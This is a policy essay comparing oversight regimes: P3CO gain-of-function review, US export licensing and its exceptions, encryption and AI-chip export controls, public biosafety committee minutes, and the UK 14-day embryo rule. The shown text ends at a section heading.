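In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted the results of an experiment in which they had put the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. NIAID had supported some of the team's work, and one of its officials said the team had not described this experiment in its grant applications or progress reports. The university said it didn't have to, because it had paid for the experiment itself, and that its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work.

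Both sides could be right about the facts. P3CO review applied to proposals for health department money, so an experiment that a university paid for did not require it, even in a laboratory that also had federal grants. As with Facebook's experiment on its users, the need for review depended on whose research it was rather than on the risk to the public. The local biosafety review makes this case less worrying than Facebook's, however.

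The select agent rules did not require anyone to tell CDC either. Since November 2021 they had covered chimeras made by adding genetic material from the 2003 SARS virus to SARS-CoV-2, but not combinations of two SARS-CoV-2 strains. According to GAO, CDC wrote even that rule only after an official at a research institution voluntarily disclosed a plan for work that could enhance SARS-CoV-2.

CDC could have closed the gap by listing SARS-CoV-2 itself, but then every laboratory that found the virus in a patient's sample during the pandemic would have had to report it. The law let the health department waive such rules in an emergency for at most 60 days. CDC's decision not to list the virus itself was therefore sensible, but it left both routine tests and some risky experiments outside the rules.

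Nobody seems to know how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens is done without federal money. White House officials could not tell GAO how much is privately funded. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Most of that research presumably falls well outside the P3CO definition.

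### Was there much to catch?

Defenders of the old system argue that reviewers saw few projects because few existed. The definition was demanding, and when the pause ended, reporters already expected only a few laboratories to get money for such work (Grens, *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens*). CDC told GAO that it had received no requests to fund such research, and the FDA had not funded any.

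Some scientists may also have changed their plans to avoid the review. The 2019 project shows that a team could continue with safer methods after the group objected, and others may have dropped risky experiments before anyone referred them, which would be the deterrence of Regime C. But the Congressional Research Service found no public data on projects that investigators withdrew after referral. Some of the abandoned work may have been useful. The pause delayed for years two projects that reviewers eventually judged worth doing.

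The defence plausibly explains the small number. It is less convincing for EcoHealth, where staff did see a possible problem in 2016 and again in 2020. Each time they asked the grantee for more information, accepted its explanation and added a condition to the award. They may have been right about the definition, but the departmental group existed to make this kind of judgement and had no stake in the grant.

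Referring doubtful cases could have delayed projects by months, and 50 weak cases a year would have left the reviewers less time for the four serious ones. But they received only four referrals in seven years and could have handled many more before running short of time.

NIH could run a fairly inexpensive audit to find out how many close calls there were. NIAID's internal committee was meeting weekly in 2016 and kept agendas, one of which lists the EcoHealth grant. An outside panel could take the projects that this committee or the program staff considered but did not refer, and decide again whether to refer them, without seeing the original decisions. If the panel would have referred only one or two more, the defenders are right. The audit could be small because it would start with projects that somebody had already found worrying, but it would miss any project that nobody at NIAID had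 questioned.

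## What do exceptions do to an export licensing regime?

Exceptions allow about two-thirds by value of the sensitive American exports that would otherwise need an individual licence to leave the country without one. This happens even though licensing officials have a detailed list of what needs review, the power to refuse applications, and heavy penalties for anyone who evades the licensing rules. They decide nearly 40,000 applications a year, whereas P3CO reviewers saw four projects in about seven years.

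### How a licence requirement works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of dual-use items, which are mainly commercial but could also help an army or a weapons program. It also controls some less sensitive military goods. Its control list describes each item and gives it a code. Exporters use the code to check whether they need a licence for the country, buyer and intended use, so the same sensor may need a licence for one country but not another. Exporters also generally need a licence to send any item under the bureau's rules to the foreign companies and institutions on a separate blacklist, the Entity List.

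Most exporters classify their own products. They can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling, but its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2023 gives an average wait of 201 days, compared with 38 days for a licence decision. So this regime also relies on self-identification, and the wait gives exporters a reason not to ask. Mistakes can be expensive, though. In 2023 the bureau fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for continuing to supply the Chinese company Huawei after a rule change had led its two main competitors to stop.

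Sharing knowledge can require a licence too, even within the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technical data to an Iranian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Iran, which the bureau calls a deemed export.

An exporter who does need permission can apply for an individual licence or use a licence exception, which allows the export without a licence if it meets set conditions. There are exceptions for equipment sent abroad temporarily, for replacement parts and for most encryption products. The exporter usually decides whether the conditions are met, keeps the records and enters the exception's code on the shipping declaration. The code lets the government total the exports made under each exception, even though no official reviewed the individual shipments.

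### What the licensing officers see

The 2020 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statistical Analysis of U.S. Trade with the World*, and the 2023 figures come from the annual report.

| | Applications | Approved | Returned without action | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods, software and technology, 2020 | 38,203 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| Deemed exports, 2020 | 1,216 | 87.8% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
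| All applications, fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 13% | 2% |

Officials return an application without action when, for example, it is incomplete, the applicant withdraws it or the export turns out not to need a licence. Some of these returns are clerical, but others are effectively refusals. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that counting returned applications lowers the approval rate for exports to China by 20 percentage points.

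Reviewers are stricter with blacklisted buyers. From 2018 to 2023, according to the National Law Review, they considered 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved 2,641, or 67%. The approved applications were worth about $335 billion and the rest $545 billion, so the approval rate by value was only 38%. These sums are the maximum that companies asked to sell, and actual shipments are usually far smaller, but the approval rate by value still shows that reviewers did not approve applications automatically.

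The current leadership of the Bureau of Industry and Security disagrees. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications, because it granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List. The bureau granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The drop is large, but a count of approvals is weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

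The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2024) judged that licensing officers' work was adequate to reduce the risk of wrongly approving exports to China. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the auditors read 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found that none broke the regulations. If those 76 were a random sample, up to about 4% of the approvals could still have been improper. A more serious limit is that the auditors checked compliance with rules that left out some important technology. Since October 2022, American companies have not needed a licence to release certain technology and source code for advanced chips to Chinese nationals working in the United States, although the same rules restricted sales of the chips to China.

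### What moves without review

In 2020, American companies exported $6.5 billion of goods under licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security and $14.3 billion under its exceptions. Exceptions covered 68.6% of the trade subject to a licence requirement. The share was about the same in fiscal year 2023, with $8.5 billion under licences and $18.2 billion under exceptions. It was higher for advanced-technology exports in 2014, when exceptions covered 91% of those subject to a licence requirement, according to the bureau's *Summary of U.S. Exports to the World Calendar Year 2014*.

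The European Union has a similar mechanism, the general authorisation, which lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without an individual licence. The European Commission counted 133,470 authorisations and notifications for dual-use trade in 2024, and member states reported 487 denials. About 85% of the authorisations and notifications fell under general authorisations, but the EU-wide ones covered only €9 billion of trade, compared with €24 billion for individual licences. European officials therefore seem to review the more valuable shipments one by one.

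The Bureau of Industry and Security defends its exceptions as a way to reduce paperwork and let exporters ship less sensitive items faster (*2025 Supporting Statement 0694-0137*, 2025). If the $18.2 billion of exports shipped under exceptions had needed individual licences at the same rate per dollar as licensed exports, the bureau would have received about 81,000 more applications in 2023, roughly tripling its workload. Even without those applications, the bureau can be slow. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export chips, some of them to allies such as Canada and Japan, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

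Exceptions make the regime workable, but how well they are drafted largely determines how much danger it can catch. If danger were spread evenly across the trade, perfect reviewers could stop at most about a third of it, because they see only about a third of the trade. If the exceptions were drafted well enough to let through only a tenth of the danger, the same reviewers could stop 90%.

### One thesis, two answers

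The largest gap for scientists is the exclusion for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An exclusion is broader than an exception because it takes the work outside the regulations altogether. This one goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985 amid fears that the Soviet Union was collecting American university research. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any work that national security required it to control.

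Suppose a doctoral student at an American university finds a better way to make a heat-resistant material, using a technique covered by the control list, and wants to send her thesis to a colleague abroad. According to an official question-and-answer guide in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the thesis is not subject to the regulations if her work qualifies as fundamental research, so she can send it. Otherwise, she needs a licence or an exception before sending it.

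Whether she needs a licence could depend on her contract with her sponsor. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns researchers that they lose the exclusion if the university lets a sponsor approve publications or keep foreigners off the project. Even a side agreement between the sponsor and the lead researcher is enough. So one clause in the contract may mean she needs a licence for the same thesis that would otherwise not require one.

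The exclusion can also apply to work with blacklisted institutions. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that a collaboration with an institution on the Entity List needs no licence as long as it stays within fundamental research. The exclusion covers only information, so any equipment or material that the scientists send is still subject to the licensing rules.

Excluding published research from licensing looks backwards if the aim is to prevent misuse. A dangerous method reaches far more people in a journal than in a private email, yet the email may need a licence and the article doesn't. But there is a good argument for the exclusion. A government can't control what anyone can read in a library, and open publication lets other scientists find mistakes and build on the work. The exclusion also gives researchers a reason to reject secrecy clauses. However, it provides no way to find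 the rare paper that is dangerous to publish, so another regime has to do that.

### How the encryption trigger came apart

For most of the Cold War, the State Department treated encryption as a munition and required exporters to get permission to send almost any strong cipher abroad. In the late 1970s academics began to publish serious cryptography, and officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, feared that the papers would help its targets. Justice Department lawyers advised in 1978 that requiring a licence for such publications would violate the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education proposed a compromise in which cryptographers could choose to send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes but not require them.

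Software was harder to handle because a program is both a text and a working tool. In 1994 the State Department allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export a textbook that contained the source code of several ciphers, but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code. A federal court dismissed his challenge in 1996. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who had been told as a graduate student that he needed a licence to publish his own cipher. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

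By then the government had already loosened them several times.

| Date | What exporters could do |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Get quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits |
| End of 1996 | Apply to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department for non-military encryption, and export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way to recover keys |
| End of 1998 | Export 56-bit products to most countries after one technical review, without the promise |
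| January 2000 | Export products with keys of any length to most buyers after one technical review, and publish source code after notifying the government |

The limits on key length show how quickly a numerical threshold can become outdated. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in 56 hours, using a machine that cost less than $250,000. The same machine would have needed about three seconds for a 40-bit key. The rules therefore let American companies sell foreigners encryption that a moderately rich criminal could break.

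Many people think relaxing the controls was right, mainly because the United States had no monopoly on strong encryption. Foreign programmers could write strong ciphers themselves or type in code from an exported textbook, so the controls cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to get it. Burns (2015), an export lawyer, still saw no real reason to control encryption software, on the same grounds. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption to protect their customers. The weak versions made for export also did lasting damage. As late as 2015, attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys from the 1990s, because the software still supported them.

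Intelligence and police agencies opposed relaxing the export rules, warning that strong encryption would hide criminals and hostile governments. They were right, and the risk did not fall when the rules changed. On a strict reading this is trigger erosion, since nobody had shown that encryption had become less useful to enemies. But there was plenty of evidence that the rule no longer reduced the risk much and that it created new risks. That seems a good enough reason to relax a trigger, provided that officials give this reason openly and don't pretend that the danger has gone away.

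Strong encryption stayed on the control list, but its exception grew to cover nearly all encryption. In 2020 the exception accounted for $8.9 billion of exports, which was 62% of all trade under the bureau's exceptions and more than the $6.5 billion exported under all its licences. The list alone therefore overstates how tightly the United States controlled encryption.

### A licence to publish

In 2012 the Dutch government applied export licensing to a scientific paper. While American advisers were debating whether journals should print the two bird flu studies, the government told Ron Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, would be an export under the European Union's dual-use rules. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he could have faced up to six years in prison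 and $102,000 in fines for publishing without a licence. He applied for one under protest, and the government granted it in late April.

The European Society for Virology (2015) blamed the licence for delaying Fouchier's paper until 22 June, seven weeks after Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature*. The licence can explain only part of the delay, because Fouchier had it for the last eight weeks and the American board had supported his paper only on condition that he revise it. The society made a better point about scope when it noted that it was unclear what would have happened if he had chosen a European journal, although foreign readers would have learned the same things from it.

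Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that research papers did not need export licences. European rules made exceptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. Fouchier argued that his work qualified because he wanted to understand how the virus spreads and had used well-known methods. In September 2013 the district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports the court's reasons: making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", courts should read exceptions strictly, and scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research.

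The appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in mid-2015. It held that the district court should never have taken up the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, which left nothing to decide. Erasmus got the ruling annulled, but not on its argument about the exception, so whether a paper like Fouchier's needs a licence remained open. To get an answer, a scientist would apparently have had to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prison.

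The district court's approach to self-identification was still sensible, because an exemption has no limits if researchers can declare their own work exempt and nobody can overrule them. But an export licence, like the American board's review, came only after the experiment, and Dutch officials used it because they had no other tool.

### AI chips: a trigger under negotiation

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The American chip designer Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker processor that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales too, but three months later it told Nvidia they could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

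The bureau then relaxed its rules for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption that it would deny licences with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that exports were allowed on the condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips and the Chinese buyer had procedures for screening its own customers. President Trump announced that the United States would receive 25% of the H200 sales, according to ArcaMax.

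A reasonable argument for selling the chips is that restricting a product has little strategic value if buyers can get a comparable one elsewhere, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) itself warned under the previous administration. If Chinese chips are nearly as good, the encryption precedent favors relaxing the controls. Opponents argue that American chips are far better and would strengthen China's military. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy American chips freely. Roll Call (2026) reports that his committee voted 42 to 2 that month for a bill to require licences for certain chips, despite opposition from the White House adviser David Sacks.

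Whoever is right, a share of the revenue is not evidence about risk, because paying the US Treasury a quarter of a chip's price doesn't make the chip less useful to an army. It's also hard to see what could have changed about the H20's military value between April and July 2025. The testing and screening conditions at least address the danger, but the payments suggest that the trigger changed partly because the two sides had agreed on a price.

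Mast published the licence data on 19 November 2026, so what happened next is clearer than usual. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also reported the approvals. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

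Reviewers had therefore approved about a quarter of the chips requested. This share isn't directly comparable with the usual 85% approval rate, which counts applications rather than chips, and some of the other 2.5 million chips may still have been awaiting a decision. There are also doubts about how carefully officials reviewed the applications. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse, but the speed is a reason to examine the files.

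Approval also does not mean that the chips have shipped. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler had testified in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". When Mast released the figures, it was still unclear how many of the approved chips had arrived.

On the day of that release, the bureau tightened the rules elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers now need a licence for advanced chips used to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip might rent one abroad. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, for fear that buyers there would pass them on. Although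 written to close gaps, the rule adds a new exclusion for qualifying customers with American headquarters, subject to reporting. The government had already extended licensing beyond hardware in June 2026, when it required licences for Anthropic's AI models.

### Who may see the decisions

Outsiders learned about the chip licences only because a committee chairman disclosed them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps individual applications and decisions confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The public normally gets totals, such as the number of approvals in a year, without the buyers' names or the reasons for the decisions.

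Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping license applications confidential. A published application would show competitors who a company's customers are and what they plan to buy, and exporters might be less candid with reviewers if their answers became public. But those reasons weaken once a sale is complete, and they hardly apply to the number of chips approved for a whole country.

Congress can see more. The chair or senior minority member of the relevant committees can demand licensing information, and Rep. Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren used this right to ask about the chip sales, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks. In 2025 Congress also required the bureau to report every year on certain applications involving listed companies. Each report gives the applicant, the recipient, the item, its value and the decision, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025),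 but it is exempt from public disclosure. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that committees could already have requested everything the law gives them. The annual report is still an improvement, because committees no longer have to know what to ask for.

The November release was limited, but it revealed details that an annual total could not have. The committee's main complaint was that the bureau had approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some of those buyers joined the list only after the bureau had cleared their licences, so in those cases the reviewers had not ignored the designation.

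## Can outsiders check that a review took place?

Export licensing officials publish how many applications they approve and deny each year, but outsiders who want to check reviews of dangerous biology research have often had less information. To judge a review, an outsider needs to know that it happened, who carried it out, what they decided and why. The table shows how much of this each regime has made public.

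| Regime | That it happened | Who took part | What they decided | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC's discussion of gene therapy trials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in open meetings |
| Local biosafety committees before June 2025 | On request | On request | On request | On request, if the minutes gave reasons |
| Local biosafety committees since June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| DURC reviews under the 2012 and 2014 policies | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
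| P3CO review | Yes | No | In outline | In outline |

### Asking for the minutes

NIH has long required institutional biosafety committees to give their minutes to anyone who asks. In January 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, tested this requirement. He faxed requests for minutes to 390 committees, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022).

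*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reports that 82% of public universities, 79% of private ones and 45% of biotechnology companies eventually replied. But only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones sent minutes that contained any review of research plans. Rockefeller University said its committee had reviewed 161 plans in four and a half years but provided only one set of minutes. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii-Manoa sent minutes of two meetings and later acknowledged he had written them from memory for the Sunshine Project.

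The project's report covered 439 committees and rated fewer than 5% of them "adequate", according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. That rating came from a campaigner. Missing minutes also don't prove that nobody reviewed the work. Tulane University's committee had worked by telephone and e-mail, and the Medical College of Wisconsin had approval letters for 222 plans. NIH officials thought many universities had misunderstood broadly written rules. In May 2004 the officials sent every committee a memo, Patterson's *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (2004), and Tulane and Rockefeller say their committees then began to meet in person. So the survey changed how some committees worked, even though NIH had not penalized anyone by the time Field wrote.

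Hammond tried a harder test in 2006. He asked every registered committee for three years of minutes and picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels. He then searched federal databases for grants that seemed to need such a laboratory, and looked for each grant in the minutes. He gave the results to a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007).

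| Share of these grants with a review in the minutes | Institutions |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Some, but less than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |
| No such grants found | 32 |

An outsider could therefore confirm full review at only 2 of the 68 institutions that had relevant grants. That is alarmingly little for the public to be able to verify, but it is much weaker evidence of how many reviews took place. At 73% of the 100 institutions, the minutes did not routinely name the organisms, so Hammond often could not have matched a review to its grant even if the committee had reviewed the work.

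The informative minutes revealed problems. By Hammond's account, the University of Wisconsin's committee had let researchers handle complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at level 3, although NIH's rules required level 4. NIH, which was funding the research, had not noticed.

Undark repeated the exercise on a small scale in late 2021, asking eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent any minutes. Four eventually did, along with invitations, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. Undark observed three meetings, and those committees seemed to be working, although they had made it very hard for outsiders to find that out. At NYU Langone Health, members considered whether the safety plan for a mouse-adapted strain of the COVID-19 virus was good enough. At Columbia University, a community member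 questioned whether a laboratory could keep SARS and MERS viruses from mixing.

Secrecy therefore harms good committees as well as protecting bad ones. In a hypothetical group of 100 committees, 80 are careful and 20 are careless. When asked for minutes, three-quarters of the careful committees send usable ones, but only a quarter of the careless committees do. Of the 35 that don't, 20 are careful and 15 are careless. An outsider would be wrong about 20 committees if they condemned all 35, or about 15 if they trusted them all.

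### Minutes on the web

Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions must post the approved minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, so the public no longer has to ask for them, and NIH publishes the names and roles of all committee members. In May 2025, NIH's public list still named the institutions but not the people, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025).

Nobody seems to have published a study of how many institutions comply, and individual examples vary. Rockefeller University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* lists four meetings between July 2025 and January 2026, a clear improvement on 2004. Nova Southeastern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2025) names the members at a June meeting and records a 5–0 vote to renew a toxicity study, but the entry under "discussion" notes only that one member had not yet arrived. The committee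 may have had little to discuss, since this was an annual renewal, but a reader can't tell from the entry.

The University of Louisiana at Lafayette posted a notice that it had approved no minutes since the rule began. This doesn't break the rule, which covers only approved minutes, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the committee has met.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to go further. Under a draft template from NIH (2026), minutes would record the risks, the safeguards, the votes and the committee's reasons. Institutions could black out trade secrets, home addresses and details that would directly compromise security, but not the names of members or lead researchers. According to the table of changes from NIH (2026), they would also have to post all their incident reports, which the public can now get only through a freedom of information request. Under NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting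 Template* (2026), institutions should write these reports in lay language where possible. NIH took comments until 19 October.

Two of the proposed changes could make checking harder. One member could approve some kinds of lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, although the minutes would have to list these approvals. Institutions would also post their own rosters instead of sending them to NIH each year. Anyone looking for missing minutes can currently start from NIH's central list of committees. NIH could solve this by publishing a list of the institutions that have promised to comply.

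A researcher could study compliance with little work by drawing 100 institutions at random from the current list and looking at their websites. Repeating Hammond's comparison with grants would take longer but reveal more, because it would test whether the riskiest projects reached a committee, not just whether the committee met.

### What the health department keeps to itself

Federal reviews of pathogen research are harder for outsiders to examine, as GAO found in a study it completed in January 2026. Over two years, its auditors studied NIH, CDC, the FDA and ASPR, the four parts of the health department that fund or conduct such research. They read review procedures and forms, interviewed officials, searched public websites, and examined data on higher-risk projects from 2017 to 2024.

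GAO judged the agencies' procedures consistent with federal biosafety guidance. But it did not test whether the agencies followed them, and it left out subawards, such as the money EcoHealth passed to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. So although GAO's auditors have far more access than the public, their study doesn't show whether reviews took place as written.

The agencies publish some of their review criteria, the number of restricted experiments on the most dangerous pathogens, and short accounts of the four P3CO cases. They share more inside the government, including the unpublished DURC reports to the president's homeland security adviser, which describe the safeguards for each project.

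FDA officials said they didn't publish more because nobody required them to. NIH and ASPR officials pointed to the information already on their websites. ASPR and CDC officials supported publishing totals, including how many projects reviewers had turned down because of risk, though CDC officials wanted to take account of security and of private or proprietary information. GAO doesn't report any official arguing that publishing the totals would be dangerous.

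FDA officials also told GAO that they had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks. This may be because the agency proposes only safe work, because it fixes problems before the final decision, or because its managers approve everything. An outsider cannot tell which without the number of projects and a record of what changed.

GAO had already recommended in 2023 that the department disclose the makeup and expertise of the P3CO review group and how it applied its criteria. The department had not done so by December 2025, although it and other departments had carried out all but nine of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen safety over a decade. In response to the 2026 study, the department said it would ensure transparency once the new gain-of-function policy was in place.

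U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that GAO asked several times who sat on the P3CO group but never found out. The group's chair, Chris Hassell, said NIH staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. He at first refused to name the members even to the congressional committee that oversees the department, but later gave it some of the names in confidence.

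The department has published only summaries of the group's verdicts, so the group's reasoning is almost as hard to find as its membership. This helps explain why many people believe the group approved all of its first three projects. If the group was as strict as the department believes, secrecy kept it from getting credit for that.

### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

The threats are a serious reason to withhold reviewers' names. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded most of this work, testified that he had received death threats. Scientists who expect the same may refuse to serve, especially the most qualified, who have the most other demands on their time.

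But the department could have published each member's field, type of employer and conflicts of interest, which is close to what GAO recommended. The threats also don't fully explain why GAO could not see the names, since an auditor can keep names confidential. NIH now names the members of every registered local committee. If it recorded any harassment that followed, it could learn how much danger those members face, though people who rule on the most notorious experiments probably face more.

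Security is a stronger reason for withholding methods than for withholding decisions. A full explanation of why an experiment is dangerous can tell a reader how to do it, and a terrorist could combine harmless details from several documents into something useful. Hammond told Congress that, after more than 1,000 requests for records, he thought institutions could satisfy security concerns by removing room numbers and details of alarms and locks. Removing those details would help prevent theft but wouldn't stop someone from copying a method.

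Publishing annual totals carries neither risk. Publishing reasons is harder, especially when reviewers see only four projects in seven years, because even a vague description may identify the laboratory. Reviewers could wait until the researchers have published their results, or describe several years' cases together.

Trade secrets call for similar treatment. A company's proposal may reveal a product years before it reaches the market, but a count of proposals does not, and most secrets lose their value with time. A harder problem is that many private companies can choose whether to have a biosafety committee, and disclosure gives them another reason not to have one. In 2007 Hammond found registered committees at only five of 20 leading American biotechnology companies, and only two of the five gave him their minutes. Both were in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a local ordinance makes NIH's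 rules compulsory. Two companies are weak evidence, but they suggest that legislators can require both review and openness without driving an industry away.

Reviewers may also speak less freely if the public will read what they say. Zach Adelman chaired Virginia Tech's committee while he was seeking tenure, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough. He might have found this harder if his remarks were going to be published online. NIH's draft template sensibly addresses this by including the main points and the reasons in the minutes without requiring the name of the person who made each point. Some reviewers do speak freely in public, though. RAC's members argued openly about the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger later died, and one voted against it.

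Committees may also keep talking freely but write less down, which would be harder to detect. Nova Southeastern's entry could be an example, but one set of minutes isn't enough to tell. Researchers could compare minutes from before and after June 2025 at the same institutions, since the older ones are still available on request.

Boston University was voluntarily posting all its committee's minutes by 2022, even though its scientists study Ebola in one of the country's most secure laboratories. A separate city committee must also approve all the university's work at biosafety levels 3 and 4. Kate Mellouk, who was in charge of research compliance at the university, told Undark that the city's rules can slow research and don't necessarily make it safer. But she was objecting to the second layer of approval, and she was proud that the university had "no secrets".

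Under the July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research, the U.S. Government will require the new federal body to report its recommendations every year, but it will treat institutions' reports on privately funded work as proprietary where appropriate. The policy's rules for university review entities mention nondisclosure agreements but not public minutes. A university may therefore have to publish its biosafety committee's discussion of a routine mouse experiment while a second panel there assesses a potential pandemic virus in private. The biosafety committee would probably review the virus project too, but its minutes would mainly cover how to contain the virus rather than whether anyone should make it.

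## Which regimes have held, and what did they have in common?

Britain's licensing of embryo research, the American rules on "restricted experiments" with dangerous pathogens, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) review of research on live smallpox virus all seem to have held. Officials in all three publish more about their decisions than the P3CO reviewers did, so outsiders can check at least part of this.

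### Counting to fourteen

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Warnock admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but she wanted a number because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

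Parliament made the limit law in 1990 and set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Nobody may do research on a live human embryo without an HFEA licence. No licence can allow an embryo to grow beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes first. The streak is a groove that forms just before the embryo's cells separate into the layers that become its organs.

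*The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, gives the details. Applicants must show that their research serves one of eight legal purposes, such as treating infertility, that it has a clear end point, and that they will keep records an auditor can check. Anyone who grows an embryo for longer than the law allows can go to prison for up to ten years. The field is also small enough to monitor, with 18 licensed projects in November 2025, all listed on the HFEA's website.

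The Council commissioned reviews of the published research and found no study in which anyone had grown a human embryo past day 14, even in countries where that might be legal. Its briefing mentions no British breach or prosecution. British researchers would be unlikely to publish evidence of their own crime, so the literature cannot rule out a secret breach. But scientists do this work to publish it, and donors consent to the use of their embryos in a specific, named project, which makes it harder to obtain embryos for undeclared work.

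A better reason to doubt that the limit held is that for most of its history nobody could have broken it. In 1990 embryos survived in the laboratory for only a few days. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the ban therefore had "little if any effect" on scientists, and she questions whether it was ever a moral constraint. Researchers first reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days in 2016. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, and no longer because the technology fails. So the limit has restrained researchers for at most about ten of its 36 years.

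Even for those ten years, British law can't be the whole explanation, because nobody seems to have passed day 14 in more permissive countries either. Researchers have grown monkey embryos to about 27 days, but the same methods might not work for human embryos. Scientists abroad may also have followed the 14-day rule voluntarily, since most countries that allow embryo research have adopted it.

Scientists have meanwhile found another way to study the forbidden period, by growing stem cells into models that resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. British law does not regulate these models. Whether this is a loophole depends on the models. Current ones lack the tissues an embryo needs to implant in the womb, so switching to them is rather like switching to a weakened strain of a virus. But the Council warns that later models might develop the capacity to feel pain. It wants Parliament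 to ban implanting them but opposes regulating them as embryos, which it says has effectively halted this research in Australia.

### Moving the limit in public

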